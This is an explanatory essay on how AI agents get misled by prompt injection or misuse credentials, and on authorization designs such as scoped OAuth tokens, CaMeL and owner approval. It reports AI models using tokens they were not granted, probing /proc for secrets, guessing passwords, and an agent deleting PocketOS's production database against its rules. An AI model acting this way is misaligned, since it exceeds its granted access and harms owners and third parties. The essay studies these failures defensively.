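There is good evidence that developers can make models much harder to mislead. Anthropic tested its models in 129 browser environments that it had kept out of training, with ten attack attempts in each. With extended thinking on and no safeguards, 31.5% of attempts succeeded against Opus 4.8 and 3.7% against Opus 5. With Anthropic's strongest safeguards, none succeeded against Opus 5. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* calls this a big deal, particularly as OpenAI had said the previous December that prompt injection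 might never be fully solved.

These tests were harsher than ordinary use in one respect, because the attackers knew the environments and could keep trying. A real attacker usually doesn't know how an operator has set up the agent and risks discovery with each attempt.

However, the zero is a result for the model and its safeguards together. The safeguards, which Anthropic calls auto mode, check incoming tool results for injected instructions and use a separate classifier to block dangerous actions. They also cut the attack success rate for Opus 4.8 from 31.5% to 0.08%, well below the rate for the newer model without them. No successful attacks in 129 scenarios is statistically compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2.3% in similar scenarios, and a new method of attack could raise it.

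*Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) reports research in which training on more injection attacks left agents easier to hijack. A larger collection of attacks may mostly repeat the same one.

Even a very low rate would be of limited use to the payment company, because it doesn't know which rate applies. It can't tell from the request which model the agent runs on, what instructions the agent has or whether the operator has switched on any safeguards. In the Beam report, adding a short policy to treat tool outputs as data cut Inkling 1T's rate from 43.4% to 1.1%. The payment company couldn't tell whether the studio had included such a policy or had changed models overnight.

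Even if the company knew the model, developers' reports wouldn't settle the matter. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic's card for Opus 4.8 reports injection results separately by environment, but other developers' cards do not. In Anthropic's tests without safeguards, attacks on Mythos 5 succeeded in 0.45% of attempts in coding and 29.7% in the browser, although the attackers and the number of attempts also differed.

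Payment companies have always operated without knowing how often a customer's bookkeeper pays a forged invoice. A company could likewise treat misled agents as another source of fraud, track its disputes and price in the losses. That may work well for small payments it can reverse. It works less well for large transfers or disclosed files, where one successful attack can do lasting harm and past losses may be a poor guide to next month's attack.

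Better models will therefore make claim 4 true more often, which is a good reason for the studio to choose one, but they don't give the payment company a way to check the claim for a particular request. The company can still set limits that don't depend on the model, such as a maximum amount or a delay before the first payment to a new payee. The delay wouldn't apply to the £950 payment to Calder if the studio had paid Calder before.

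## Agents that use credentials nobody gave them

An agent can also misuse a credential when no outsider has misled it. The studio's stock agent was working on the owner's task, with no planted instructions, when it found the payment key and used it to pay Calder. The owner may even be glad that the bill is paid. But she didn't want this agent spending her money, so claim 4 is false, and so are claims 2 and 3.

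### Granted, reachable and valid credentials

Whether the stock agent may use the key is easy to confuse with whether it can get the key and whether the key works:

- A credential is valid if the service accepts it.
- It is reachable if the agent can get hold of it, which here includes a credential already in the model's context.
- It is granted if someone entitled to give it has given it to this agent for this kind of work.

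The payment company checks that the key is valid, and the studio's computer setup determines what an agent can reach. Permission to use the key depends on the owner's decision, which the file often doesn't record. If the stock agent tries the key and the payment goes through, that shows only that the key is valid.

A revoked key in an old settings file is reachable but not valid. A key in a credential broker may be valid, and its owner may have granted the agent permission to use it, but the agent can't reach the key itself. The stock agent can reach a valid payment key, but the owner hasn't granted it permission to use that key.

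### The tokens that Claude Opus 4.6 found

Anthropic's staff used early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 for their own work before its release. Anthropic's *System Card* for the model (February 2026) reports two cases in which Claude found a token and used it without asking.

In the first, a user asked Claude to make a pull request on GitHub, which is a proposal to merge changes into a project's code. Claude wasn't logged in. Instead of asking the user to log in, it searched an internal system, found a personal access token that someone had misplaced there, and used it. According to Anthropic, the model was aware that the token belonged to a different user. The token was valid, but its owner hadn't authorized Claude to use it. GitHub attributes actions taken with a personal access token to the account that created it, so its records would name a colleague who had no part in the work.

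In the second case, Claude needed to search the company's internal knowledge base but had no tool for it. It found a Slack token on the computer where it was running and used it to send a question to a Slack bot that answers questions about the knowledge base. The message appeared in a public channel, from the user's account.

Whether the user had granted the Slack token is debatable. Anthropic notes that the model was deliberately given broad permissions on that computer, and programmers often expect an agent to use logins stored on their machines. But permission to use a computer doesn't obviously include permission to post in public under its owner's name. The broad permissions don't excuse the GitHub case, because the user couldn't grant access that belonged to somebody else.

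A written warning may not help much. In another of Anthropic's cases, Claude used a feature of an internal tool in an unsupported way. To do so, it had to set a variable whose name included a threat meant for employees, "DO_NOT_USE_FOR_SOMETHING_ELSE_OR_YOU_WILL_BE_FIRED".

The card doesn't give a rate for this behavior. The cases come from hundreds of staff observations. Anthropic also ran an automated monitor on about 10% of the model's actions in Claude Code and found occasional further instances of the model aggressively searching for tokens. In separate tests, Anthropic made tasks impossible and left an obvious shortcut available, such as credentials to get past a login page. Opus 4.6 was slightly less likely than its predecessor to take such shortcuts, although it more often used other workarounds that the user hadn't approved. The two token cases are therefore weak evidence that the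 newer model was worse with credentials in particular.

Anthropic changed Claude Code to reduce the behaviour and found that instructing the model helped somewhat in coding but not when it operated a graphical interface. *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated*, a forum post about the card, objects that the card lists these behaviours without investigating what in the training produces them. That's a fair complaint, because a developer who doesn't know the cause can't tell whether new instructions have removed it.

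### Whether later Claude models still do it

Models after Opus 4.6 still sought credentials, at least occasionally. *Section 4a*, a summary of Anthropic's April card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes the model searching for credentials through "/proc", a Linux directory that exposes details of running programs, which can include their environment variables. The model sometimes obtained credentials for messaging services and APIs this way. If an owner passes a key to one tool as an environment variable, another program under the same user account may therefore be able to read it.

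Anthropic's later *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.8 (May 2026) is more encouraging. It lists no case of the model using a token it had found, and reports that the model circumvented restrictions less often than Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview, except for limits on network access. An early version did try to guess a system's root password, which would have given it full control of the machine. Anthropic also cautions that its staff had used Opus 4.8 less than Mythos Preview before release, so they had less opportunity to see bad cases.

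Anthropic's July card for Opus 5 reports very rare attempts to access a service illegitimately. In one case, the test system had accidentally logged out an intermediate version of the model, which guessed common passwords and then found another way in that someone had left open. A review of the model's training also found some instances where it worked around a restriction to reach credentials it wasn't meant to have.

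Attempts to circumvent restrictions of any kind made up less than 0.01% of the completions that Anthropic monitored. A completion is a single output from the model, and an agent may need a hundred of them for one job. At a rate of 0.01%, about 1% of jobs of that length would include an attempt, if the attempts were independent. The rate for credentials alone must be lower, because most of the attempts concerned safety filters and network limits. There is no published rate for Opus 4.6 to compare these figures with.

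Making an agent ask more often also has a downside. Some people who tried Opus 4.8 before its release complained that it stopped too early and asked unnecessary questions.

### The PocketOS deletion

In April 2026, a coding agent used a token it had found to delete a company's live data. The company, PocketOS, makes software that car rental businesses use for reservations and payments. Its agent came from Cursor, which makes a code editor, and ran on Claude Opus 4.6. The data were on Railway, a cloud hosting company. AI Incident Database's *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026), a copy of a news article, gives this sequence:

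1. The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, where developers test changes before customers see them.
2. It ran into a credential that didn't match.
3. It chose to fix the problem by deleting a Railway volume, which is a unit of storage.
4. It needed a token for that, so it searched the company's code and found one in a file unrelated to its task.
5. It sent Railway a single request.

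Written in the same form as the studio's payments, the request was:

```http
POST /graphql/v2 HTTP/1.1
Host: backboard.railway.app
Authorization: Bearer [token]

{"query": "mutation { volumeDelete(volumeId: \"3d2c42fb-...\") }"}
```

The volume contained the production database. Railway kept the volume's backups inside the same volume, so they were deleted too. The deletion took nine seconds, and the most recent backup elsewhere was three months old. PocketOS went back to that copy and began to reconstruct its customers' reservations from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway later restored the lost data from off-site disaster backups, according to Particle.news' *Claude-Powered Agent Wipes PocketOS Production Database and Backups*.

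The date of the deletion is uncertain. The article in the AI Incident Database gives "Friday, April 25", but 25 April was a Saturday. The article also places the deletion one day after a 23 April announcement by Railway, so Friday 24 April seems more likely.

The agent's reasons are less certain. When Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, asked it to explain itself, it replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment, and hadn't checked this or read Railway's documentation. It also listed the rules it had broken, including one against destructive commands without the user's approval. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database in 9 seconds”* advises treating such details skeptically because they come from the chatbot. Server records can confirm that a request arrived and which token it used, but the model generated its explanation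 afterwards, and that explanation may not describe what led to the request.

### The agent, the token or the missing confirmation

The token the agent found was valid and, unlike the GitHub token, belonged to the agent's own operator. PocketOS had created it only to add and remove web domains. The Daily WTF's *Empty Pockets* quotes Crane as saying that the company had no idea the token could also delete volumes, that Railway gave no warning when PocketOS created it, and that PocketOS would never have stored it if it had known. The agent therefore used the token to do something PocketOS had not authorized any program to do, and Railway accepted that use.

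In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, Crane puts much of the blame on Cursor and Railway, and accuses the AI industry of promoting safety before delivering it. Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, replied in public that such a deletion "1000% shouldn't be possible" and that the company had tests for this. His reply is hard to reconcile with the news article's description of the API, which let any such token delete a volume without confirmation. Railway then addressed the missing safeguard by adding a delay to deletions, according to Particle.news' *AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*.

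Outside commentators have also disagreed about the cause. Heise's *AI agent deletes data* argues that missing security measures at the cloud provider made the disaster possible. Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Wipe your own code now with agentic AI* attributes it partly to PocketOS's decision to give an agent access to production code.

Several of these faults were necessary for the loss, so blaming one doesn't excuse the others. Railway would have refused the request if the token had covered only domains. A confirmation step would have helped if a person had to complete it, but an agent that can send a deletion request can probably also type the volume's name. Backups stored separately would have made the deletion much less serious. Crane's complaint about the token's breadth is convincing, but even a token that worked as he expected would have let the agent remove his customers' web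 domains. If the agent's account of its rules is accurate, it had also received an instruction that should have stopped it.

### Credentials in a shared memory

In the GitHub case, the model had evidently identified the token as someone else's. Other agents may use the wrong person's credential because they fail to identify its owner. *Whose Credential Is It?* (Liu et al., 2026) tests how much this matters for agents that serve many people and keep a shared long-term memory. A note that an agent writes while working for Alice can turn up when it works for Bob. If the note contains Alice's password, the agent may log in as Alice and change her account, even when no attacker is involved.

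So and colleagues used AppWorld, a simulated world with 99 users and working copies of apps such as Amazon, Gmail and Venmo. They separated three events that other tests often run together:

- Exposure: another user's credential reaches the model's prompt.
- Behaviour: the agent makes a call while logged in as that other user.
- State: the other user's account is different at the end of the run.

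Multiplying the rates gives the share of runs that do damage:

```text
runs that change the other account =
      share of runs with exposure
    × share of exposed runs that use the credential
    × share of those runs that change the account
```

The formula holds in AppWorld because agents get other users' passwords only from the prompt, and only a user's own login can change the audited data. In 500 runs without memory, no agent acted in another person's account.

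The researchers filled a memory with all 763 successful logins from the users' histories and retrieved five notes for each of 414 tasks. For 84.7% of the apps the tasks required, at least one retrieved note contained another user's credential. The figure ranged from 28.9% to 99.6% across 54 ways of writing and searching the notes.

The agents rarely used what they saw. When the notes described past sessions, DeepSeek 4.1 Flash acted in another user's account in none of 60 runs. When the notes were presented as facts about the current user, DeepSeek did so in three of 60 runs and Claude Sonnet 5 did so in none of 30. In these conditions, a test that counted only exposure would have greatly exaggerated the danger.

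### The stress test

To find out when agents do use such credentials, So and colleagues built a harder test. They took an accurate memory of the user's own logins and replaced the login for one required app with another person's working login. It appeared under the heading "Credentials recorded in my previous sessions", with a statement that the agent could log in directly with these credentials. The agent could always look up the user's real password through another tool, but it could not ask the user questions.

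Every run exposed the agent to another person's credential, and each of the seven models used it in 80% to 94% of runs. DeepSeek used it in 31 of 35 runs and changed the other person's account in 10, or about 29% of all its runs. Sonnet 5 had the highest rate of changed accounts, at 43%. These rates leave out some harm because the audit detects only changes, so it misses an agent that only reads someone's Gmail.

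These rates don't estimate how often misuse happens in real products. So and colleagues concede that an agent that used the credential was arguably following instructions, because the memory was written in the user's voice and offered the credential for use. Of the three properties, the credential was reachable and valid, and the text made it look granted.

Two features of the test mattered most: the user's own credential was missing, and the agent had only one other person's credential to use. When the researchers restored the user's credential alongside the other person's, misuse fell from 31 of 35 runs to one for DeepSeek and to none for Sonnet 5. With three other people's credentials instead of one, misuse fell to 10 runs for DeepSeek and three for Sonnet 5. The user's credential could easily be missing in a shared memory, because for 79.5% of required apps in the large store, the search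 retrieved only other people's notes.

In 29 runs, the agent used another person's login and still passed AppWorld's official test of the task, the usual check for success. In one of them, a user named Andrew Brown had asked for a pair of earbuds. The agent passed all nine checks even though it logged in as Katie Simpson, charged $230 to her saved card and had the earbuds sent to her address.

### Naming the owner

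So and colleagues then kept the credential the same and changed only the wording around it. For a Gmail login that belongs to Norman Smith, four of the versions looked roughly like this:

```text
Record:            gmail: username=norman@..., password=...
Record with tag:   gmail: username=norman@..., password=... [account owner: Norman Smith]
Unnamed note:      Earlier session: logged into Gmail with username norman@..., password ...
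Named note:        Earlier session for Norman Smith: logged into Gmail with username norman@..., ...
```

The table shows how many of 35 runs used the other person's login.

| Model | Record | Record with tag | Unnamed note | Named note |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| DeepSeek 4.1 Flash | 31 | 23 | 9 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 31 | 28 | 20 | 1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 28 | 15 | 12 | 0 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 33 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
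| GPT-6 Luna | 28 | 12 | 1 | 0 |
| Grok 4.7 | 28 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 30 | 28 | 18 | 0 |

The last two columns differ only in whether the notes name the owner. Across 305 paired runs, which include an earlier set of 30 tasks for DeepSeek and Sonnet 5, naming the owner reduced misuse from 92 runs (about 30%) to one (0.3%). The 30% baseline is for unnamed notes, which already caused much less misuse than the records did (80% to 94%, first column). Putting the owner's name first in the line also reduced misuse with records, to four runs for DeepSeek and three for Sonnet 5, though a repeat gave seven and two.

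The models might only have been comparing the owner's name with an email address that contained it. To test this, the researchers used 35 tasks in which the usernames were phone numbers. Both DeepSeek and Sonnet 5 used the unnamed credential in 17 runs and never used the named one.

Naming a credential's owner in notes has a small drawback. When the memory contained only the user's own credentials, agents with named notes completed three to five fewer tasks out of 35 than agents with no memory. They also looked up passwords they already had, and did so more often than agents with records. The narrative style seems to cause the extra look-ups, because unnamed notes led to about as many, and a record that began with the owner's name didn't lead to them.

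### How much ignorance of the owner explains

The results are good evidence that what an agent is told about ownership affects how it uses a credential. False information had the opposite effect from true information. When the notes wrongly named the current user as the owner, DeepSeek used the other person's login in 13 of 35 runs and Sonnet 5 in 19. When the false name came first in a record, those counts rose to 32 and 30. Agents also needed to know whom they were working for. They misused logins from notes that named an owner in nine of 95 runs without the line that introduced the user, compared with one of 390 with it.

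Giving agents a rule without labelling the records worked less well. The researchers told agents to use a stored credential only if it belonged to the person making the request. Misuse fell from 31 runs to 13 for DeepSeek, but only to 25 for Sonnet 5.

But including the owner's name in the prompt did not always stop the agents. Sonnet 5 and gpt-oss-120b used the records tagged with the owner's full name in 28 of 35 runs, and the agent that bought the earbuds had seen such a tag too. So and colleagues can't say whether the tag failed because of its position or its grammar, since both changed between the versions. Agents also seldom checked whose account they were in. In the earlier set of tasks, Sonnet 5 looked at the account's profile in only five of the 116 runs in which it had logged in as the wrong person.

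The study's most important limit is that the user's real password was always available, so the agents never had to choose between using another person's credential and failing the task. Claude faced something closer to that choice in the GitHub case, where it could either ask its user to log in or use the token it had found. Anthropic reports that the model knew about the other user, so ignorance of who owned the token is a poor explanation for what it did.

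| Case | Whose credential it was | Would the owner's name have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub token | A colleague's | Probably not, since the model was aware that it belonged to someone else |
| Slack token | The user's own | Probably not, since the doubt was whether she would allow a public message |
| PocketOS token | The operator's own | No, but a note of its purpose might have |
| Stress test | Another user's | Yes, in nearly every run with a named note |

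Nobody has tested whether a note such as "for domains only" would work as well as an owner's name. It might not, since the agent at PocketOS reportedly broke a general rule it had been given against destructive commands. But a purpose written beside the token would be more like the specific information that helped in the stress test.

It's also uncertain how far the results apply outside AppWorld. Most of the notes came from templates. In a smaller trial, an agent handled customer service for a simulated shop. The notes it retrieved included another customer's record in 86 of 115 tasks, but it was no more likely to open the wrong account than it was without a memory. That system required the agent to authenticate the customer before acting.

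An owner's name is still only text, so other text can override it. In ten tasks, So and colleagues added an unverified claim of authorisation to a memory that named the owners. DeepSeek then acted in the named person's account in nine runs and Sonnet 5 in eight; neither did so without the claim. They therefore recommend taking the owner's name from the user's login session and using it in addition to a separate memory for each user. Of the storage arrangements they compared, only separate memories removed the exposure completely.

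## Limiting a credential to one task

A note such as "for domains only" beside a token helps only if the model reads it and complies. If the purpose is part of the credential, the service can enforce it. The studio's payment token has only the scope "payments:create". The owner sent her agent one invoice, for £1,840 from Northgate Print, but the scope would also allow a payment of £950 to Calder Paper.

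### Naming the payee and the amount

OAuth has a standard for more exact permissions, RFC 9396. Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell, in *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests*, add a parameter called "authorization_details", which holds structured data about what the client wants to do. One of the standard's examples is a bank transfer. With the studio's details filled in, it looks like this:

```json
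[{"type": "payment_initiation",
  "actions": ["initiate"],
  "locations": ["https://api.payments.example/v1/payments"],
  "instructedAmount": {"currency": "GBP", "amount": "1840.00"},
  "creditorName": "Northgate Print Ltd",
  "creditorAccount": {"iban": "GB33BUKB20201555555555"},
  "remittanceInformationUnstructured": "INV-2071"}]
```

The agent's program includes these details when it sends the owner to the authorization server. The consent page can then ask her to approve a payment of £1,840.00 to Northgate Print instead of payments in general. If the authorization server puts the same details in the token, the payment service can compare them with the request and refuse to pay Calder. The account number matters as much as the name, because a forged invoice may list a thief's account number under Northgate's name.

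A thief who copies this token can at most pay Northgate's bill. The token protects the owner less against her own agent. If the agent believes the page about invoice CP-310, it will ask for a token that names Calder and £950, and the payment will match that token. But the owner can refuse that payment, or a fixed rule can block it, before the token is issued.

Approving every payment would be tedious for a studio with forty suppliers. The payment company could define a broader type of permission, such as "these suppliers, up to £2,000 each, until the end of the month". A macaroon could hold the same limits.

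Since each company can define its own types, the agent's program has to find out which fields a service expects. The IETF draft *OAuth 2.0 RAR Metadata and Error Signaling* (2026) would let a service refuse a request and return the details to use in the next authorization request. This would help the program get the format right, but if the agent had tried to pay Calder, the returned details would presumably name Calder too.

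### Transaction tokens

Tokens can also leak inside the payment company. Its public API may send a payment to one internal program that checks for fraud and another that moves the money. Kasselman and colleagues warn that if these programs pass along the studio's access token, an attacker who finds it in a log or crash dump can start a new transaction for a larger amount.

To avoid this, the API exchanges the access token for a transaction token when the payment request arrives. The issuer adds facts about the payment and about the caller. With made-up field names, the token might contain:

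```json
{"transaction_id": "tx-90417",
 "user": "studio-owner",
 "payment": {"payee": "Northgate Print Ltd",
             "amount": "1840.00", "currency": "GBP"},
 "caller": {"client": "studio-agent", "ip": "203.0.113.20"},
 "exp": 1791383460}
```

The program that moves the money checks its instructions against the token. An attacker can't use the token for another transaction, change the amount or present it as an access token to the public API. The token also expires quickly.

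The issuer takes the payee and the amount from the request, so a request to pay Calder would produce an accurate transaction token for Calder. The token protects a payment from changes made after the company has accepted it.

### Paying an invoice once

A token that names one payment doesn't by itself limit how often the agent makes it. Making the token single-use seems the obvious remedy, but Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Single-Use Tokens*, describe how the agent can still pay twice:

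1. The owner confirms the payment to Northgate, and the issuer creates a single-use token.
2. The payment goes through, but the reply gets lost.
3. The agent's program reports a timeout, and the model asks for the payment again.
4. The issuer, which keeps track only of tokens, creates a new one.
5. Northgate receives £3,680.

Xu and colleagues use the term "semantic replay" for an agent proposing an equivalent action again when the outcome of the first is uncertain. They gave models from three families 282 high-risk actions and made the outcome of each uncertain in one of four ways. The agents proposed an equivalent action in 39.8% of 10,152 runs. The rate was 58.0% after a lost reply, 46.0% after a timeout, 31.0% after an ambiguous result and 24.0% after a handover or restart. Every run included one of these faults, so the figures don't show how often agents pay twice in ordinary use.

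Their remedy, CapLease, keeps a permanent record of the owner's decision:

```text
authorization = (action, confirmation, budget)
```

The action includes the user, the operation with all its arguments, and the resource. The budget is the number of times the agent may perform the action, in this case once. If the agent asks again, the issuer finds the existing record and does not increase the budget.

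Before the agent's program contacts the payment company, CapLease marks the payment as "prepared" and calculates an idempotency key for it. Every retry uses the same key, so the company can recognise the payment and return the earlier result. If the company ignores these keys, CapLease can still limit how many payments the program starts, but it can't guarantee that a retried payment happens only once.

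CapLease prevented every duplicate in the 282 test workflows. The Secret-Use Delegation Protocol, which ties an approval to one operation, stopped reuse of the same grant but allowed a new grant every time. In that test, both grants came from one confirmation. If the owner had to confirm again on her phone, she could refuse, though she might reasonably assume the first payment had failed. An ordinary ledger on a server worked as well as CapLease, so a credential broker could add this protection without a new token format.

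The ledger also has to treat "£1,840" and "1840.00 GBP" as the same amount. Rules written for each tool cut the share of equivalent requests that went undetected from 13.9% to 0.9%.

### An approval that has gone out of date

Suppose the owner approves Northgate's invoice at nine. At ten she finds that the leaflets are misprinted and withdraws her approval. At eleven the agent, which read the approval at nine, sends the payment. The payee, the amount and the invoice are unchanged, so a check of those details passes.

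Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, proposes commit-time authorization, under which the service checks permission in the same step that makes the payment. It requires up to five kinds of evidence:

| Evidence | What it would establish for the invoice |
|---|---|
| Grant | The owner's approval of this exact payment is still in force |
| Premise | The invoice is still the version she approved |
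| Dependency | Anything that had to happen first, such as a delivery check, has happened |
| Binding | The payee, amount and reference match the ones she approved |
| Eligibility | Nobody has cancelled or replaced the job |

All the evidence must belong to the same approval. Suppose the owner approves version 1 of the invoice, Northgate sends version 2, and she approves that too but later withdraws her approval of version 2. Her approval of version 1 still stands. A service that checked separately for an approval in force and a current invoice would find both, even though she no longer approves paying version 2.

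The check works as follows:

1. The agent proposes the payment and names the approvals that might cover it. It can't write or alter the evidence.
2. Trusted software collects signed statements from whoever is responsible for each fact, such as the approval service and the document store.
3. A monitor called CommitGate verifies the signatures and looks for one approval with complete, current evidence.
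4. The payment service repeats the check and makes the payment in one indivisible operation, so nothing can change in between.

The last step is difficult if the approvals are on another company's system. In that case, the approval service issues a single-use, short-lived reservation for the payment, and the payment service uses it up as it pays. If the owner withdraws her approval after the reservation is issued, the payment can still go through until the reservation expires.

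To see whether agents notice such changes by themselves, Santos-Grueiro gave five models 18 tasks on test services. The prompt told them to make a change only while the approval and its conditions still held. The researcher then withdrew the approval or changed a condition partway through. The table shows how many of 36 runs ended with an unauthorised change when the service didn't check:

| Model | No signal | Notice of the change | Status tool available |
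|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 26 | 15 | 26 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 | 10 | 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 | 0 | 22 |

Claude Fable 5's row leaves out runs that Anthropic's service refused to answer. An agent could not have seen some of the changes without a signal, but in 14 runs an ordinary read would have revealed the change, and GPT-5.6 Sol still went ahead in eight of them. A status tool helped only the models that used it. GPT-5.6 Sol checked it after the change in 34 runs, and Sonnet 5.5 did so in 12.

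When the service did check, no unauthorised change went through, but this was guaranteed because the service and the scoring applied the same rule. A test with LangChain, a toolkit for building agents, shows why the service needs to check. LangChain asks a person to approve an action and later carries it out without rechecking the facts. In 23 runs where the facts changed after approval but before the action, all 28 pending changes went through without authority, and the model had no turn in which it could have noticed the new facts. With the check added, the service refused all 28.

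In a software test, GPT-5.6 Sol, Fable 5 and Sonnet 5.5 lost permission to publish code to production in 12 runs. After the service refused their requests, they published to a separately approved test site in 11 of those runs, as their instructions allowed, and stopped in the other.

The check added less than a millisecond on average to an operation of about 50 milliseconds. Unnecessary refusals are a bigger problem. In one test, each approval applied to a whole record, so a change to an unrelated field blocked the action. For the studio, correcting a typo in the printer's address could stop the payment until the owner approves it again. But if the policy leaves out a relevant fact, the service won't check it.

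The meaning of a request can change after the owner approves it, even if the request itself stays the same. *Approve the Effect, Not the Tool Call* calls this stale consent. For example, if the owner approves "pay Northgate's latest invoice", a new invoice may arrive before the agent pays. The paper's remedy includes a trial run that shows what the action would do.

### Where the payee's name came from

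The agent's own program can also refuse a payment because of the source of its details. The best-known design of this kind is CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025. As Xu and colleagues summarise it, CaMeL separates trusted control flow from untrusted data. One model sees the owner's request but none of the outside material, and writes a short program. For "pay this and file the receipt", the program might be:

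```python
invoice = read_scan("invoice.png")
payee   = extract(invoice, "payee")
amount  = extract(invoice, "amount due")
receipt = make_payment(payee, amount)
save_file(receipt)
```

The "extract" steps use a separate model that reads the scan but has no tools. If the scan contains an instruction to email the customer list to a stranger, no email is sent, because the program has no step for sending one. Likewise, a program for comparing paper prices would have no payment step, so the web page about CP-310 couldn't trigger a payment.

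CaMeL also records where each value came from and checks it against a policy before every tool call. Here the payee and amount came from the scan. A policy that rejected all payees from outside documents would block every invoice. A more useful policy would require the payee and account to match the studio's supplier list, and accept amounts from the scan up to £2,000. A forged invoice in a listed supplier's name could still get through, but the money would go to that supplier's real account.

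Debenedetti and colleagues tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking and travel tasks in which the material agents read contains injected instructions. CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks with its security guarantees in force, compared with 84% for an undefended system. That seven-point loss seems acceptable for payments. CaMeL has most trouble when the next step depends on the contents of a document, as in "do whatever the printer's email asks", because the model that plans the steps can't read the email.

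Later designs apply similar checks to individual parts of a tool call. PACT tracks the source and authority of each argument. In the comparison by Xu and colleagues, it let through 1.4% of actions that were unauthorised from the start and 3.2% of those whose details changed later. Progent, which applies programmable rules about what an agent may do, let through 11.0% and 17.0%. Neither stopped repeated payments. *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) requires authority for the protected fields and separately for making the call. For example, the studio could protect the payee field but let the reference number come from any source.

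Tracking sources doesn't protect the agent's judgement. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) treats that protection as a separate condition. If the owner asks the agent to choose the best paper merchant on her supplier list, false claims on Calder's website about its paper can sway the choice, even though the payee and account would still come from her list.

### Asking the owner

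When no rule can settle whether a payment is acceptable, the system can ask the owner. Kasselman and colleagues recommend doing this outside the agent with Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication (CIBA), a protocol from the OpenID Foundation. For the invoice, it would work like this:

1. The agent's program asks the authorization server for permission and identifies the owner.
2. The server sends a notification to her phone.
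3. She approves or refuses there, without giving the agent a password.
4. If she approves, the server issues the token to the agent's program.

Many agents instead ask the owner to confirm in the agent's own window, which can catch honest mistakes. Kasselman and colleagues write that this confirmation does not by itself constitute authorization, and that the agent must obtain a verifiable grant from the authorization server. The agent's program both displays the question and reports the answer, so the payment company has no independent evidence that the owner clicked anything.

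*Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) describes a case from a two-week security test in which an agent asked twice for confirmation before a destructive reset. The person who had requested the reset answered both times, but that person wasn't the agent's owner.

Asking the owner to approve a request on her phone doesn't protect her if the agent writes the text she sees. She might approve "Pay Northgate £1,840" while the request names Calder as the payee. For payments made by people, European rules already require the payer to see the amount and payee, and the approval code becomes invalid if either changes. *What You Approve Is What Executes* (Weng, 2026) proposes a similar rule for agents. As in the Secret-Use Delegation Protocol, trusted software outside the agent describes the actual request, and the approval covers only that request.

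The source of the description can greatly affect whether an action is approved. In one of Kodathala and colleagues' tests, the user wanted a report emailed to their boss, and the agent secretly added another recipient. Fifteen language models acted as approvers, and all of them approved the email when shown the agent's description but refused it when shown one generated from the request. Using a second device gave no measurable benefit over a trusted prompt on the same machine, although such a prompt offers little protection if an attacker controls the machine. None of these tests involved human approvers.

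Payment requests are fairly easy to describe because they have few fields. Weng's prototype had to explain computer commands, which is harder. It allowed 10.0% of 1,330 known ways to abuse ordinary programs without prompting for approval. It also prompted for approval in 95.9% of 28,798 examples of normal use, mostly because it couldn't determine what the command would do. Trusting more programs would reduce prompts but let more abuse through.

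Frequent prompts lead to approval fatigue, in which people stop reading what they approve. tianpan.co (2026) cites an Anthropic figure that Claude Code users approve 93% of permission prompts. Anthropic linked this to fatigue, though most of those requests may have deserved approval. An attacker can also wear people down deliberately. In Kodathala and colleagues' simulations, flooding a simulated human approver with requests succeeded 45% to 60% of the time, even against the researchers' own design.

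More specific permission options may reduce the number of prompts. The owner might readily approve "Northgate, up to £2,000 a month" but might hesitate over "always allow payments".

Approvals that are acceptable one at a time can add up to something she has forbidden. If she has told the agent to pay Calder no more than £1,000 until the paper arrives, two payments of £900 before then break the rule, though either alone would be fine. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) tests a review screen that shows what the next action would complete. Reviewers made fewer unsafe approvals and decided faster with this screen than with a log of the same evidence, but the sample was too small to give confidence in the difference in unsafe approvals.

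### From a sentence to a permission

All of these methods need an exact statement of what the owner wants, but she typed "pay this and file the receipt". Someone has to decide whether "this" includes the late fee at the bottom of the invoice, whether the agent may pay again if Northgate sends a correction, and which folders it may use. Kasselman and colleagues don't specify how to translate her request into an exact statement, but they expect this to happen in a planning step before the agent requests authorization.

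If the agent's model translates the task into permissions after reading outside text, an attacker who can mislead the model can also influence the permissions. CaMeL avoids part of this problem by planning before it reads outside text, but somebody still has to write its policies. Like South and colleagues, Ibrahim and Li would rather limit which resources an agent can access than list its permitted operations, and they suggest reusing existing access rules. This approach works well for a folder of receipts, but less well for payments if the existing rules let the owner pay anyone.

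Mistakes in describing tools and their data can undo the later checks. Xu and colleagues ran 9,584 security cases with correct descriptions, and none led to an unsafe action. Unsafe actions occurred in 97.1% of cases when they labelled tools that change things as read-only, and in 94.1% when they treated outside material as the user's own. The researchers introduced these errors deliberately, so the results measure the damage from a wrong description, not how often a model would write one.

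Kodathala and colleagues tested a related skill, judging whether an exact action matches a request. With descriptions generated from the actual request, the 15 models caught 98% of attacks, up from 30% with the agent's own descriptions. The models also refused 16% of harmless actions that resembled attacks, mostly because of a placeholder left in the test material. Writing a permission is probably harder than checking one, because the writer has to think of limits that aren't in the request.

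For routine jobs, a developer can translate the task into permissions in advance. A template for "pay an invoice" could take the account from the supplier list and the amount from the invoice, and allow one payment within 30 days. A template is much harder to write for "sort out the studio's bills while I'm away", because even the owner may not know which payments she would approve.

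## Who permits an agent's requests, and who answers for them

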